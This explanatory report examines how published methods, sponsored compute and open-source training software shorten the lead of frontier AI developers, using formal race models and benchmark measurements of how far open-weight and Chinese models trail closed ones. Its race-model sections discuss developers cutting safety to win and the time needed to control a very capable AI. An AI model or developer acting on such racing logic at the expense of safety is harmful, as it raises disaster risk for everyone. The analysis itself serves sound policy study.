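# What speeds the spread of AI capabilities: published methods, sponsored compute and open-source software

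## What AI diffusion is, and what counts as a lead

AI diffusion is the spread of AI models, and of the methods, code and data behind them, from the developer that made them to other developers and the public. When one company builds a more capable system, others usually match it some months later. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched several of its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Publishing how a system works, giving other developers computing power, and releasing training software as open source may shorten this interval.

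### What goes into a model

A large language model is a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. The numbers are called weights, or parameters. During training, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text, measures how badly it predicts each next word and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Anyone who has the finished weights, the code to run them and enough hardware has the model's abilities without repeating the training.

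A developer needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled staff to produce a model's weights. Compute means processing power, and a model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, identify OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A language model's data is mostly text. Algorithms cover the model's internal design, the training procedure and the many settings chosen before a run starts. The staff choose those settings, keep thousands of processors busy on one job and work out why runs fail, so a great deal of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, as Pilz and colleagues stress.

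A finished model's training compute also understates the compute needed to develop it. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A follower could in principle skip many of those experiments if others had published what works. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese followers, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

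Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues write this as $p = f_a(b)$, where $b$ is the compute budget, $f_a$ the efficiency of the algorithms and $p$ the performance of the resulting model. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy at classifying images halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it, roughly, as the raw computation developers would have needed to reach the same performance if algorithms had not improved. A training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as last year's therefore counts as $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by last year's standard.

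Effective compute is a convenient but rough measure, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists its weaknesses. The same technique might cut compute needs by a factor of two on a very small model and ten on a very large one, so two developers who read the same paper may not gain equally from it. Algorithmic progress may also reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it adds new ones. Effective compute combines both effects in one number, although followers rely on the savings and leaders need the new abilities.

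### How models and methods spread

Ben Cottier studied how models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) spread, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He uses the word "artifact" for anything that can pass from one developer to another, whether a trained model, a dataset, code or an algorithmic idea. Artifacts travel by several routes:

- Open publication: the developer makes the artifact public, or lets someone else do so.
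- Replication: another team trains a new model from scratch to match an existing one. Cottier's test is an identical architecture and benchmark scores within 2% of the original's.
- Incremental research: a team makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a model that is as good or better.
- Independent discovery: two teams arrive at the same result separately.
- Leaks: employees talk, or change jobs and take what they know with them.
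- Theft: an intruder or a spy copies weights, code or documents.
- Distillation: a team trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which it can often collect as an ordinary customer.

Independent discovery is not, strictly speaking, diffusion, because nothing passes from one team to another. It belongs on the list because it limits how much the other routes can explain. If a rival would have found a method on its own six months after it was published, publication sped that rival up by six months at most.

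The mix of routes changes over time. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues observed that efficiency gains had come to spread mainly through people changing employers, because the leading companies had grown reluctant to publish them. A model can also become easier to reproduce while its developer keeps it closed, as other groups publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of method. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade.

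### Methods, compute, software and weights

Published methods, sponsored compute and open-source software each give another team something different that makes a capable model easier to build, but none of them provides the model itself.

A developer that publishes algorithmic details lets others learn its method. OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 paper described the model's architecture, data and algorithms, so a team that read it knew the method but still had to find processors to run it on. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contained almost no such information.

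Compute sponsorship gives a developer the means to train a model, but not the knowledge of which model to train or how. The sponsor may donate hardware, provide free or cheap time on its own machines, or give money for compute. Governments sponsor compute, as do cloud companies that want someone to test their equipment.

Open-source training software reduces the engineering needed to train a large model. A very large model does not fit on one processor, and much of the difficulty lies in splitting the work over hundreds or thousands of processors without leaving most of them idle. Megatron-LM, which the chip company Nvidia first released in 2019, is free code that does this. A team that uses it still needs compute, data and a plan, but fewer engineers who have trained such models before.

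These categories overlap a little. A paper that gives its settings saves other teams some compute, because they don't have to run experiments to find them. Training code is partly a publication, because anyone who reads it can see how its developers made training efficient. But a developer can still share one and withhold another. OpenAI published GPT-3's settings but not the software that trained it, so the researchers who extended Megatron-LM had to spend time making up for the missing software.

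Releasing weights differs from all of this because the recipient gets the finished capability. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses "open-weight" only for models whose makers provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), an account of the architecture and enough code to run the model. People can reach a closed model only through an interface such as a chat window. An open-weight developer may still keep its training code, data and methods to itself, so a company that downloads the weights catches up for the moment without learning how to make the next model.

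The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the release of weights as irreversible because people who already have a copy keep it, although removing the file from hosting sites stops many casual users. Everyday usage blurs the line between weights and software. For example, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, titled his 2024 essay in favor of open models "Open Source AI is the Path Forward."

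### Lead time

Lead time is the number of months between one developer reaching a level of capability and another developer reaching the same level. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. If o1-preview was the first closed model to cross a threshold and R1 was the first open-weight model to cross it, the lead is about 4.3 months.

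The 4.3-month lag can be counted forward from September 2024, as the time until an open model matched the closed one, or backward from January 2025, as the time since a closed model of equal strength came out. Only the backward count can be calculated for the present, because open models have not yet matched today's best closed models.

Announcement dates can overstate a lead. DeepMind's documentation dates its model Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3, to December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. DeepMind announced Gopher a year later, so an outsider would have measured a lead of nineteen months. The size of a lead also depends on what is measured. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a hard measure such as the error in predicting text, from capabilities, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves steadily while capabilities may appear abruptly, so a follower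 can be close behind on the error measure and still lack the ability that people care about.

The length of a lead also depends heavily on who the follower is. A rival top laboratory already has the staff and processors, and may lack only the idea or the conviction that it will work. Other followers lack much more. DeepMind took seven months to build a better model than GPT-3, but 23 months passed before Meta offered researchers the weights of an equally good one. Rethink Priorities estimated an 85% chance that, by then, no academics, very small companies, independent groups or state laboratories had produced a publicly known equivalent on their own.

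A lead over other states and a lead over open-weight developers are also separate measures, although many of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. Epoch AI puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, and open-weight models an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Running a model is also easier than training one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year, but the owners of those cards did not train them.

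Followers can progress faster without reducing the leader's advantage. Epoch AI points out that if a technique helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. The lead in months is roughly the gap divided by the follower's rate of progress, so it can shrink even when the gap does not.

### Why the length matters

When an AI capability first appears, few actors have it, and everyone else has time to prepare before it spreads. Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that reaching the frontier costs more each year, while reaching any fixed level of ability costs less. A government that fears one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, therefore cannot keep it scarce for long and should use the interval to strengthen defences. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying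 the spread, and forecasters can lengthen it by recognising earlier what is coming.

How long a lead needs to be depends on how long the defence takes to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations before wider release. According to a July 2026 article in Lawfare, a few weeks might have been all that software makers such as Mozilla needed to find and patch flaws in their software. Vaccines take far longer to develop than patches.

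A developer with a lead of several months can also spend some of that time on safety testing without losing first place, and Pilz and colleagues expect the gap to narrow if leaders put safety ahead of capability. They add that a joint pause in development would probably work only while few actors can build the dangerous system. A drawback of having so few actors is that the first developers to reach a new capability face little competition and may have a full monopoly for a time.

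Some doubt that policy can do much about the interval. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that the core techniques are well known, that adversaries, especially states, can match the frontier within months, and that attempts to stop the spread would constantly erode. It still accepts that modest measures could give defenders more time. The dispute is over how many months anyone can add or remove, which depends on the effects of the three practices.

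### Why one practice is hard to isolate

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to reproduce GPT-3 and in 2022 released a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI copied the model's settings from OpenAI's paper, trained it on processors that the cloud company CoreWeave provided free, and built on Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft. The model benefited from all three practices, and nobody knows how much later it would have been released without the free processors or without the paper, or whether it would have been released at all.

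Better chips and publicity also helped other developers catch up with GPT-3. The chips Meta used to match GPT-3 in 2022 were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used, and this gain didn't depend on anyone sharing research or sponsoring compute. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the developers who followed, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source tools, but the ranking is one researcher's judgement from nine cases.

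Published methods, sponsored compute and open-source software often come together, which makes their effects hard to separate with any kind of evidence. A formal model separates them by assumption. Benchmarks measure the length of a gap but not its cause. Case studies can trace which help a team used, but they can't show what EleutherAI, for example, would have done without CoreWeave. Statistical comparisons across many models also struggle to separate the effects, since a team that reads the papers can also download the software. Changes in disclosure rules in other industries can sometimes isolate the effect of publication, but it is hard to know how far findings about another technology apply to AI.

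## What simple models predict when developers share

The simplest formal models of AI diffusion use little more than arithmetic on compute to estimate how many months ahead the leading developer is. Race models treat developers as players who choose how much risk to take, so they help assess whether a shorter lead is good.

### Why leaders stay ahead as training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues start from money. A developer invests $i$ dollars in training compute. The price performance of hardware, $f_h$, determines how many operations the money buys, so the compute budget is $b = f_h(i)$. Putting this budget into the earlier formula for performance, $p = f_a(b)$, gives

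$$p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i),$$

where $f_c$ stands for what they call compute efficiency. Chips get cheaper per operation and algorithms improve, so $f_c$ rises over time and the same investment buys a better model.

As training becomes more efficient, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. The same investment also yields better performance, which they call the performance effect. This helps the richest developer as well as the poorest.

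Suppose that Capability X appears once performance passes a certain level. A company with a large budget gets there first. As efficiency improves, a firm with a moderate budget gets there too, and later an individual does. But the same improvements also applied to the large company's budget, so by then it has a much better model and the ranking of the three hasn't changed.

This result holds only while higher performance keeps adding value, and sometimes it stops doing so. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little room for improvement, and a voice-controlled device that recognises only a fixed list of commands gains nothing from knowing rarer words. Near such a ceiling, the performance effect does little for the leader while the access effect still helps everyone else, so followers catch up. The leader may still keep its customers if switching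 is inconvenient. In fields such as automated trading, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal.

The result also depends on efficiency gains reaching everyone. But large developers hire many of the best researchers, find improvements first and often keep those improvements to themselves. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outside customers do. Large developers also raise their spending faster than others. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. All of this widens the gap between large developers and the rest. Releasing weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, narrows it because recipients don't have to make the investment themselves.

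Pilz and colleagues draw their curves to illustrate the idea and do not estimate the slopes. Their model therefore explains why a lead persists, but it can't be used to estimate how many months the lead lasts or by how many months a published paper would shorten it.

### A formula for the lead in months

Two further assumptions turn the idea into a formula. The formula is a home-made simplification, not a published result, and its inputs are illustrative. Assume that performance depends only on effective compute, and that the leader and the follower both multiply their effective compute by $G$ every year. If the leader has $R$ times as much as the follower, the follower reaches the leader's present level after $L$ years, where $G^L = R$. Hence

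$$L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}.$$

When the follower arrives, the leader has also moved on by a factor of $R$, so the lead stays the same length.

Suppose the leader has ten times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, so $R = 30$. Suppose also that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so $G = 10$. The lead is then $\ln 30 / \ln 10 \approx 1.48$ years, or 17.7 months. Each kind of help lowers $R$.

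| Help given to the follower | R | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 17.7 |
| The leader publishes its algorithms at once | 10 | 12.0 |
| A sponsor triples the follower's compute | 10 | 12.0 |
| Free software doubles the useful work from the follower's hardware | 15 | 14.1 |
| The leader publishes its algorithms six months late | 17.3 | 14.9 |
| Immediate publication, tripled compute and the software together | 1.7 | 2.7 |

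Help that triples a developer's effective compute saves 5.7 months, whether it comes as a paper or as processors, and help that doubles it saves 3.6. The savings from separate kinds of help add up. In the table, 12 of the 17.7 months come from the leader's larger compute, and publishing methods does not remove them. The same help saves more months in a slower field. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, publishing the algorithms would save 8.2 months instead of 5.7.

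The late-publication row is based on the assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year. A follower that reads everything six months late works with algorithms $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ times worse than the leader's, which adds 2.9 months to the lead. The lead grows by only about half the length of the delay because algorithms supply only about half of the yearly growth (on a logarithmic scale), and the follower's growing stock of compute supplies the rest.

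Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lead even when the leader and follower benefit equally. If a stream of open research makes algorithms improve 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold for both, the leader is still 30 times ahead, but $G$ rises to 15 and the lead falls from 17.7 months to 15.1. The lead stays shorter only while the faster growth lasts. A single threefold improvement that both adopt on the same day cuts the lead from 17.7 months to 12, where it stays for a year. The lead then gradually returns to 17.7 months as the follower works through the levels that the leader skipped that day.

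Openness could also slow the field down. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points to a tradition in economics, going back to Joseph Schumpeter, which holds that firms invest in research because they can keep the profits for a while. A rule that forced every developer to publish might therefore reduce investment. Bostrom thinks one developer choosing to be more open would probably still speed progress, because it spares others duplicate work and leaves their incentives mostly unchanged. In the example, publishing the algorithms would lengthen the lead only if growth fell from tenfold a year to less than about 4.8-fold.

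The formula goes wrong for very short leads. A follower that learns a method only when the leader publishes it still has to train a model. If that takes three months, the lead can't be shorter than three months, even though the last row of the table gives 2.7. Preparing data and testing the model take further time. The lead can be shorter only if the follower started before publication. A follower with a tenth of the leader's processors would need 30 months to repeat a three-month run exactly.

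It also fails when growth rates differ. If the leader grows twelvefold a year and the follower eightfold, the follower needs 19.6 months to reach the leader's present level. A year later, it needs 22 months to reach the leader's level at that time. RAND modelled a more extreme version called "decisive economic advantage", in which the leader's AI earns money and speeds up further work until rivals can no longer catch up. In that case, a sponsor's gift of compute only delays the follower's defeat, unless it also raises the follower's growth rate.

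Diffusion has the opposite effect. An article in Lawfare argues that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too, and gives the example of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A single value of $R$ does not capture such cases, because a follower that learns a general idea can do more with it than its originator did.

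Not every follower gets the full threefold gain from a paper. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone", where a team is skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it alone. A rival top laboratory might have found the method within weeks anyway, and a hobbyist can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the zone depends on what the developer releases. An original insight matters most to strong teams. Code matters most to weaker teams, since strong ones can write their own from the paper. Weights matter most to people who can't afford the training run.

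### What a short lead does to caution

The best-known argument against a short lead is that it makes pausing harder. Bostrom imagines that a developer has finished an extremely capable AI and needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. If a less careful rival is three months behind, the developer that does this work loses its lead, and perhaps its influence over what follows. Openness makes this situation more likely, because once everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are compute and data. It also adds competitors, which makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. On the numbers above, a leader that published all its algorithms would keep a 12-month lead, long enough for the six months of work, but the lead would be too short if rivals also had sponsored compute and free software.

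Making an AI safe may also reduce its performance. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If that slowdown is equivalent to a hundredfold cut in effective compute, it uses up two years of lead when effective compute grows tenfold a year.

A lead can differ from the time available for a pause, though. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint in AI development, separates the calendar lag (how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now) from the catch-up time (how long the leader could stop and still be ahead). Its follower starts six months behind and advances partly by its own research and partly by diffusion. The difference matters most where the leader has shared a lot. The follower that is 12 months behind because it reads all the leader's papers would get no new ones if the leader stopped. If it depended on them entirely,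 it would then grow only 3.3-fold a year, from compute alone, and would need 23 months to catch up. If it could have found the algorithms by itself, it would need 12. So dependence on the leader's research restores some of the time for a pause that sharing took away, provided that nobody else is publishing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the link between lead and caution as a game. Each team draws a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first AI, which works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

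Suppose every team can see the others' capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the next by $\Delta$. If the leader's safety is $s$, the second team can win by lowering its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$, for a payoff of about $s - \Delta$. If it doesn't, the leader wins and the second team gets $s(1 - e)$. Cutting safety stops being worthwhile when $s - \Delta \le s(1 - e)$, or $s \le \Delta / e$. The leader can therefore raise its safety to $\Delta / e$ before the second team gains by undercutting it.

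With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses safety of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If sharing methods halves the lead, the risk rises to 70%. But Armstrong and his co-authors also list sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to build trust, and if sharing halves enmity as well, the risk falls back to 40%. In this model, openness therefore reduces risk only if enmity falls proportionally more than the lead, and nobody has measured that for AI companies. Adding teams raises the risk when capabilities are public. At full enmity and $\mu = 0.5$, the average risk is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. A sponsor that funds a new competitor adds a team, however the funding affects the gap between the existing teams.

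Those percentages mean little in themselves because they come from arbitrary units. The model also makes strong simplifying assumptions. Teams choose their level of safety once, the first AI ends the game, and no team learns from another.

### Newer race models

Later models drop some of these features, and the case against a short lead gets weaker, though it doesn't disappear.

Extra compute has a more mixed effect in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Firms in its model divide resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. With more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. More resources per firm always bring the goal closer, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below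 a critical level. According to an account of the paper by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), additional resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms then have enough for both speed and safety. Sponsoring compute might therefore lower the risk if the compute goes to one of a few existing developers, and raise the risk if it creates a new one.

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) in response to a September 2026 call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development so that safety work could keep up. In their model, two racing firms each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, while a safety threshold rises at a constant rate $g$ that is below the firms' top speed. Whenever the better AI model is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit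 grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the disaster risk a race would bring. If it is below $(1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$, the firms can't sustain a slow pace. If it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, racing regardless of what the other does is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing course. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. With $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

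In the restrained outcome, the leader slows down and lets the follower catch up, and then both advance no faster than safety does. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower to slow down afterwards, which is close to the reverse of Bostrom's worry. Fudenberg and Koh also observe that a follower that catches up slowly makes the leader less willing to wait. This suggests that helping the follower catch up could make mutual restraint easier, but that goes beyond their model, in which firms gain capability only through their own work.

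In another model, from Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader does share knowledge. The laggard gives up one dangerous line of research, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power, and the paper compares the laggard to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Paying the laggard in cash may fail because a leader that gets far enough ahead has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard can foresee this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to rejoin the race if the leader cheats. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

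Some evidence suggests that being far behind is itself dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player ahead faster, but raised that player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a model of two rival states, the shared risk can fall when a very hostile laggard catches up. Both results count against the assumption that a longer lead always makes a race safer, but neither covers a company deciding whether to release a model, and a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

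Information about who is ahead should be considered separately from information about how to build the model. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams usually take more risk when they know one another's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that this knowledge raises risk between close rivals but lowers it between distant ones, since a team that learns it is hopelessly behind may give up. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. These findings differ largely because of timing, since secrecy helps when teams choose their precautions once, while transparency helps when they can watch each other and respond. A developer can be open about its capabilities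 without publishing its algorithms, so an argument for this kind of transparency isn't an argument for sharing methods.

### The case for openness, and who gains from misuse

Most arguments for openness concern things that race models leave out, and Bostrom makes several of them himself. Outside critics may help safety more than capability, because failures of ability show up quickly, while it is easier to fool oneself about an AI's safety. Large organisations have a disproportionate advantage if every developer must make every discovery in-house. And developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose a race have less reason to sacrifice safety to win. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in remarks reprinted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He saw a greater near-term danger in people getting everything they read through a few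 companies' closed systems than in misuse of open models.

Bostrom argues that many AIs might not keep one another in check, because developers who share a code base may also share its flaws. He doesn't conclude that AI research should be closed. Knowledge released long before AI becomes dangerous will have spread anyway by the time it matters, so early openness does little harm, and a developer could publish now and stop later. But because a developer can reverse a policy of openness, the policy doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits. The argument for early openness also weakens as very capable AI gets closer. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Bostrom's answer also depends on the aspect. He favours openness about safety techniques and goals almost without reservation, and has doubts mainly about source code and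 algorithms.

Misuse raises a different question, because the people who misuse AI may not be in the race. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. For flaws in ordinary software, they think disclosure usually favours defence, because attackers might well find the flaw anyway, and the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user in an automatic update. AI misuse tends to exploit habits that are much harder to correct. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice relied on people recognising one another by voice, which no patch can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

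They caution that this is not an overall judgment of publishing, because they leave out economic growth, scientific progress and the public's ability to see what companies are doing. They also reject the common excuse that a paper does no harm because another group would soon publish the same thing. They argue that a researcher should ask which decision the whole field ought to adopt. That rule is sensible for ethics but works poorly for forecasting, which has to account for what others would have found anyway.

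Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, apply similar reasoning to finished models. They accept that open-sourcing has done far more good than harm so far, but expect that some future models will be too dangerous to release, at least at first. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards and train it further for harmful purposes. Seger and colleagues recommend staged release and controlled access for researchers to keep many of the benefits. Much of their argument applies only weakly to published methods and training software, which don't give anyone a finished model and mainly make misuse easier for states, companies and well-funded groups.

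## Benchmark measurements of the lead

The formula for the lead in months depends on assumed inputs, whereas benchmarks provide actual dates. In most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models are three to ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of that range comes from the choice of tests and counting rules, so a change of method can easily look like a change in the lead.

### Timing the gap on single benchmarks

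The analysis that produced the 4.3-month figure for o1-preview and R1 timed threshold crossings in the same way on all 17 of its benchmarks, which gave about 110 gaps. Nine of the benchmarks are public, so anyone can download the questions. The other eight are private, meaning their makers withhold most or all of the questions.

No benchmark has scores for every model, so at each threshold the analysts asked whether the two recorded models were plausibly the first to cross it. They dropped the threshold if an untested model had probably crossed it much earlier. If the same two models accounted for several thresholds on one benchmark, the analysts counted the pair once. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model from Anthropic, made these judgements, and the analysts overruled some of them, always to keep a data point it had rejected.

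A forward-looking series lists each gap under the date when the closed model crossed the threshold, and a backward-looking series lists it under the date when the open model did. The most recent averages in a forward-looking series are always too low, because they leave out gaps that are still open. If closed models cross three thresholds in January and open models reach them after 3, 6 and 12 months, the true average gap is 7 months. A forward-looking average for January calculated that May would include only the first gap and give 3 months.

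A backward-looking series records those gaps in April, July and the next January, when they close, so its latest value is comparable with its earlier ones. But if closed models make a sudden jump, the measured gap doesn't grow until an open model matches it. A model can also close a gap longer than its own lag. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, closed a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, but was itself less than ten months behind the frontier.

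Counting backward, the analysts found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Both gaps were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since. The two groups have no benchmark in common, which makes the shared trend more believable. The evidence for the early part of the trend is weaker because developers reported many of the 2023 and 2024 scores, including about 70% of those on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using Chinese models instead of all open models gives nearly the same results back to July 2024, but before that, Chinese models were notably further behind.

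### Epoch AI's combined index

Most models have scores on only some benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being useful once every new model gets nearly everything right. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by fitting a statistical model to the available scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

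In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, and no closed model surpassed it until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

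The four-month average that Epoch AI reported for January to May 2026 is weak evidence of a growing lead. Four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval. The earlier estimate also averaged the gap over score levels, while the new one averaged it over calendar days.

The rule for deciding when an open model has caught up matters more than the difference between those two dates. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark scores, recalculates the index each time, and counts an open model as matching a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher would raise the May figure from four months to six.

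The measured lag also depends on which earlier model it is counted from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is 8.4 months counted from GPT-5 and 5.0 months counted from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's method counts from the model that scored higher than Kimi, in this case Gemini 3 Pro. If the lag were measured as the time between two models reaching a fixed score, it would depend on whether that score was 150 or 151.

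The average gap of 8 ECI points in 2026 also suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch AI compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The data therefore support estimates from four to about eight months, and the low figure depends on a generous definition of "level".

In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated the lead at about a year, and it later gave the range as 5 to 22 months. The October 2025 estimate was three months, but it was an average that also covered 2023 and 2024, so much of the drop must come from the change of method and not from a shrinking lead.

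### American and Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models against American ones. It also estimates one ability score from many benchmarks. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a difference of $\Delta$ points multiplies them by $10^{\Delta/400}$. According to Digital Today, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, scored about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, from January, so its odds of solving a task are about 3.2 times as high. If Kimi K2.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 76% of the time.

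In autumn 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That November, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to then, though still behind American models. CAISI first estimated the size of the lag when it tested V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the frontier. The closest American match was GPT-5, then eight and a half months old.

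Two months later Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches its overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which implies lags of about six and four months. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most.

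The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing one skill such as finding a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

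The upper end comes from simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long job. It also warns that open models may not soon repeat the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

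The ranking of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced that same July, depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in tests by the evaluator Arena. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, puts it tenth on Vals Index v2, a ranking based on practical office work.

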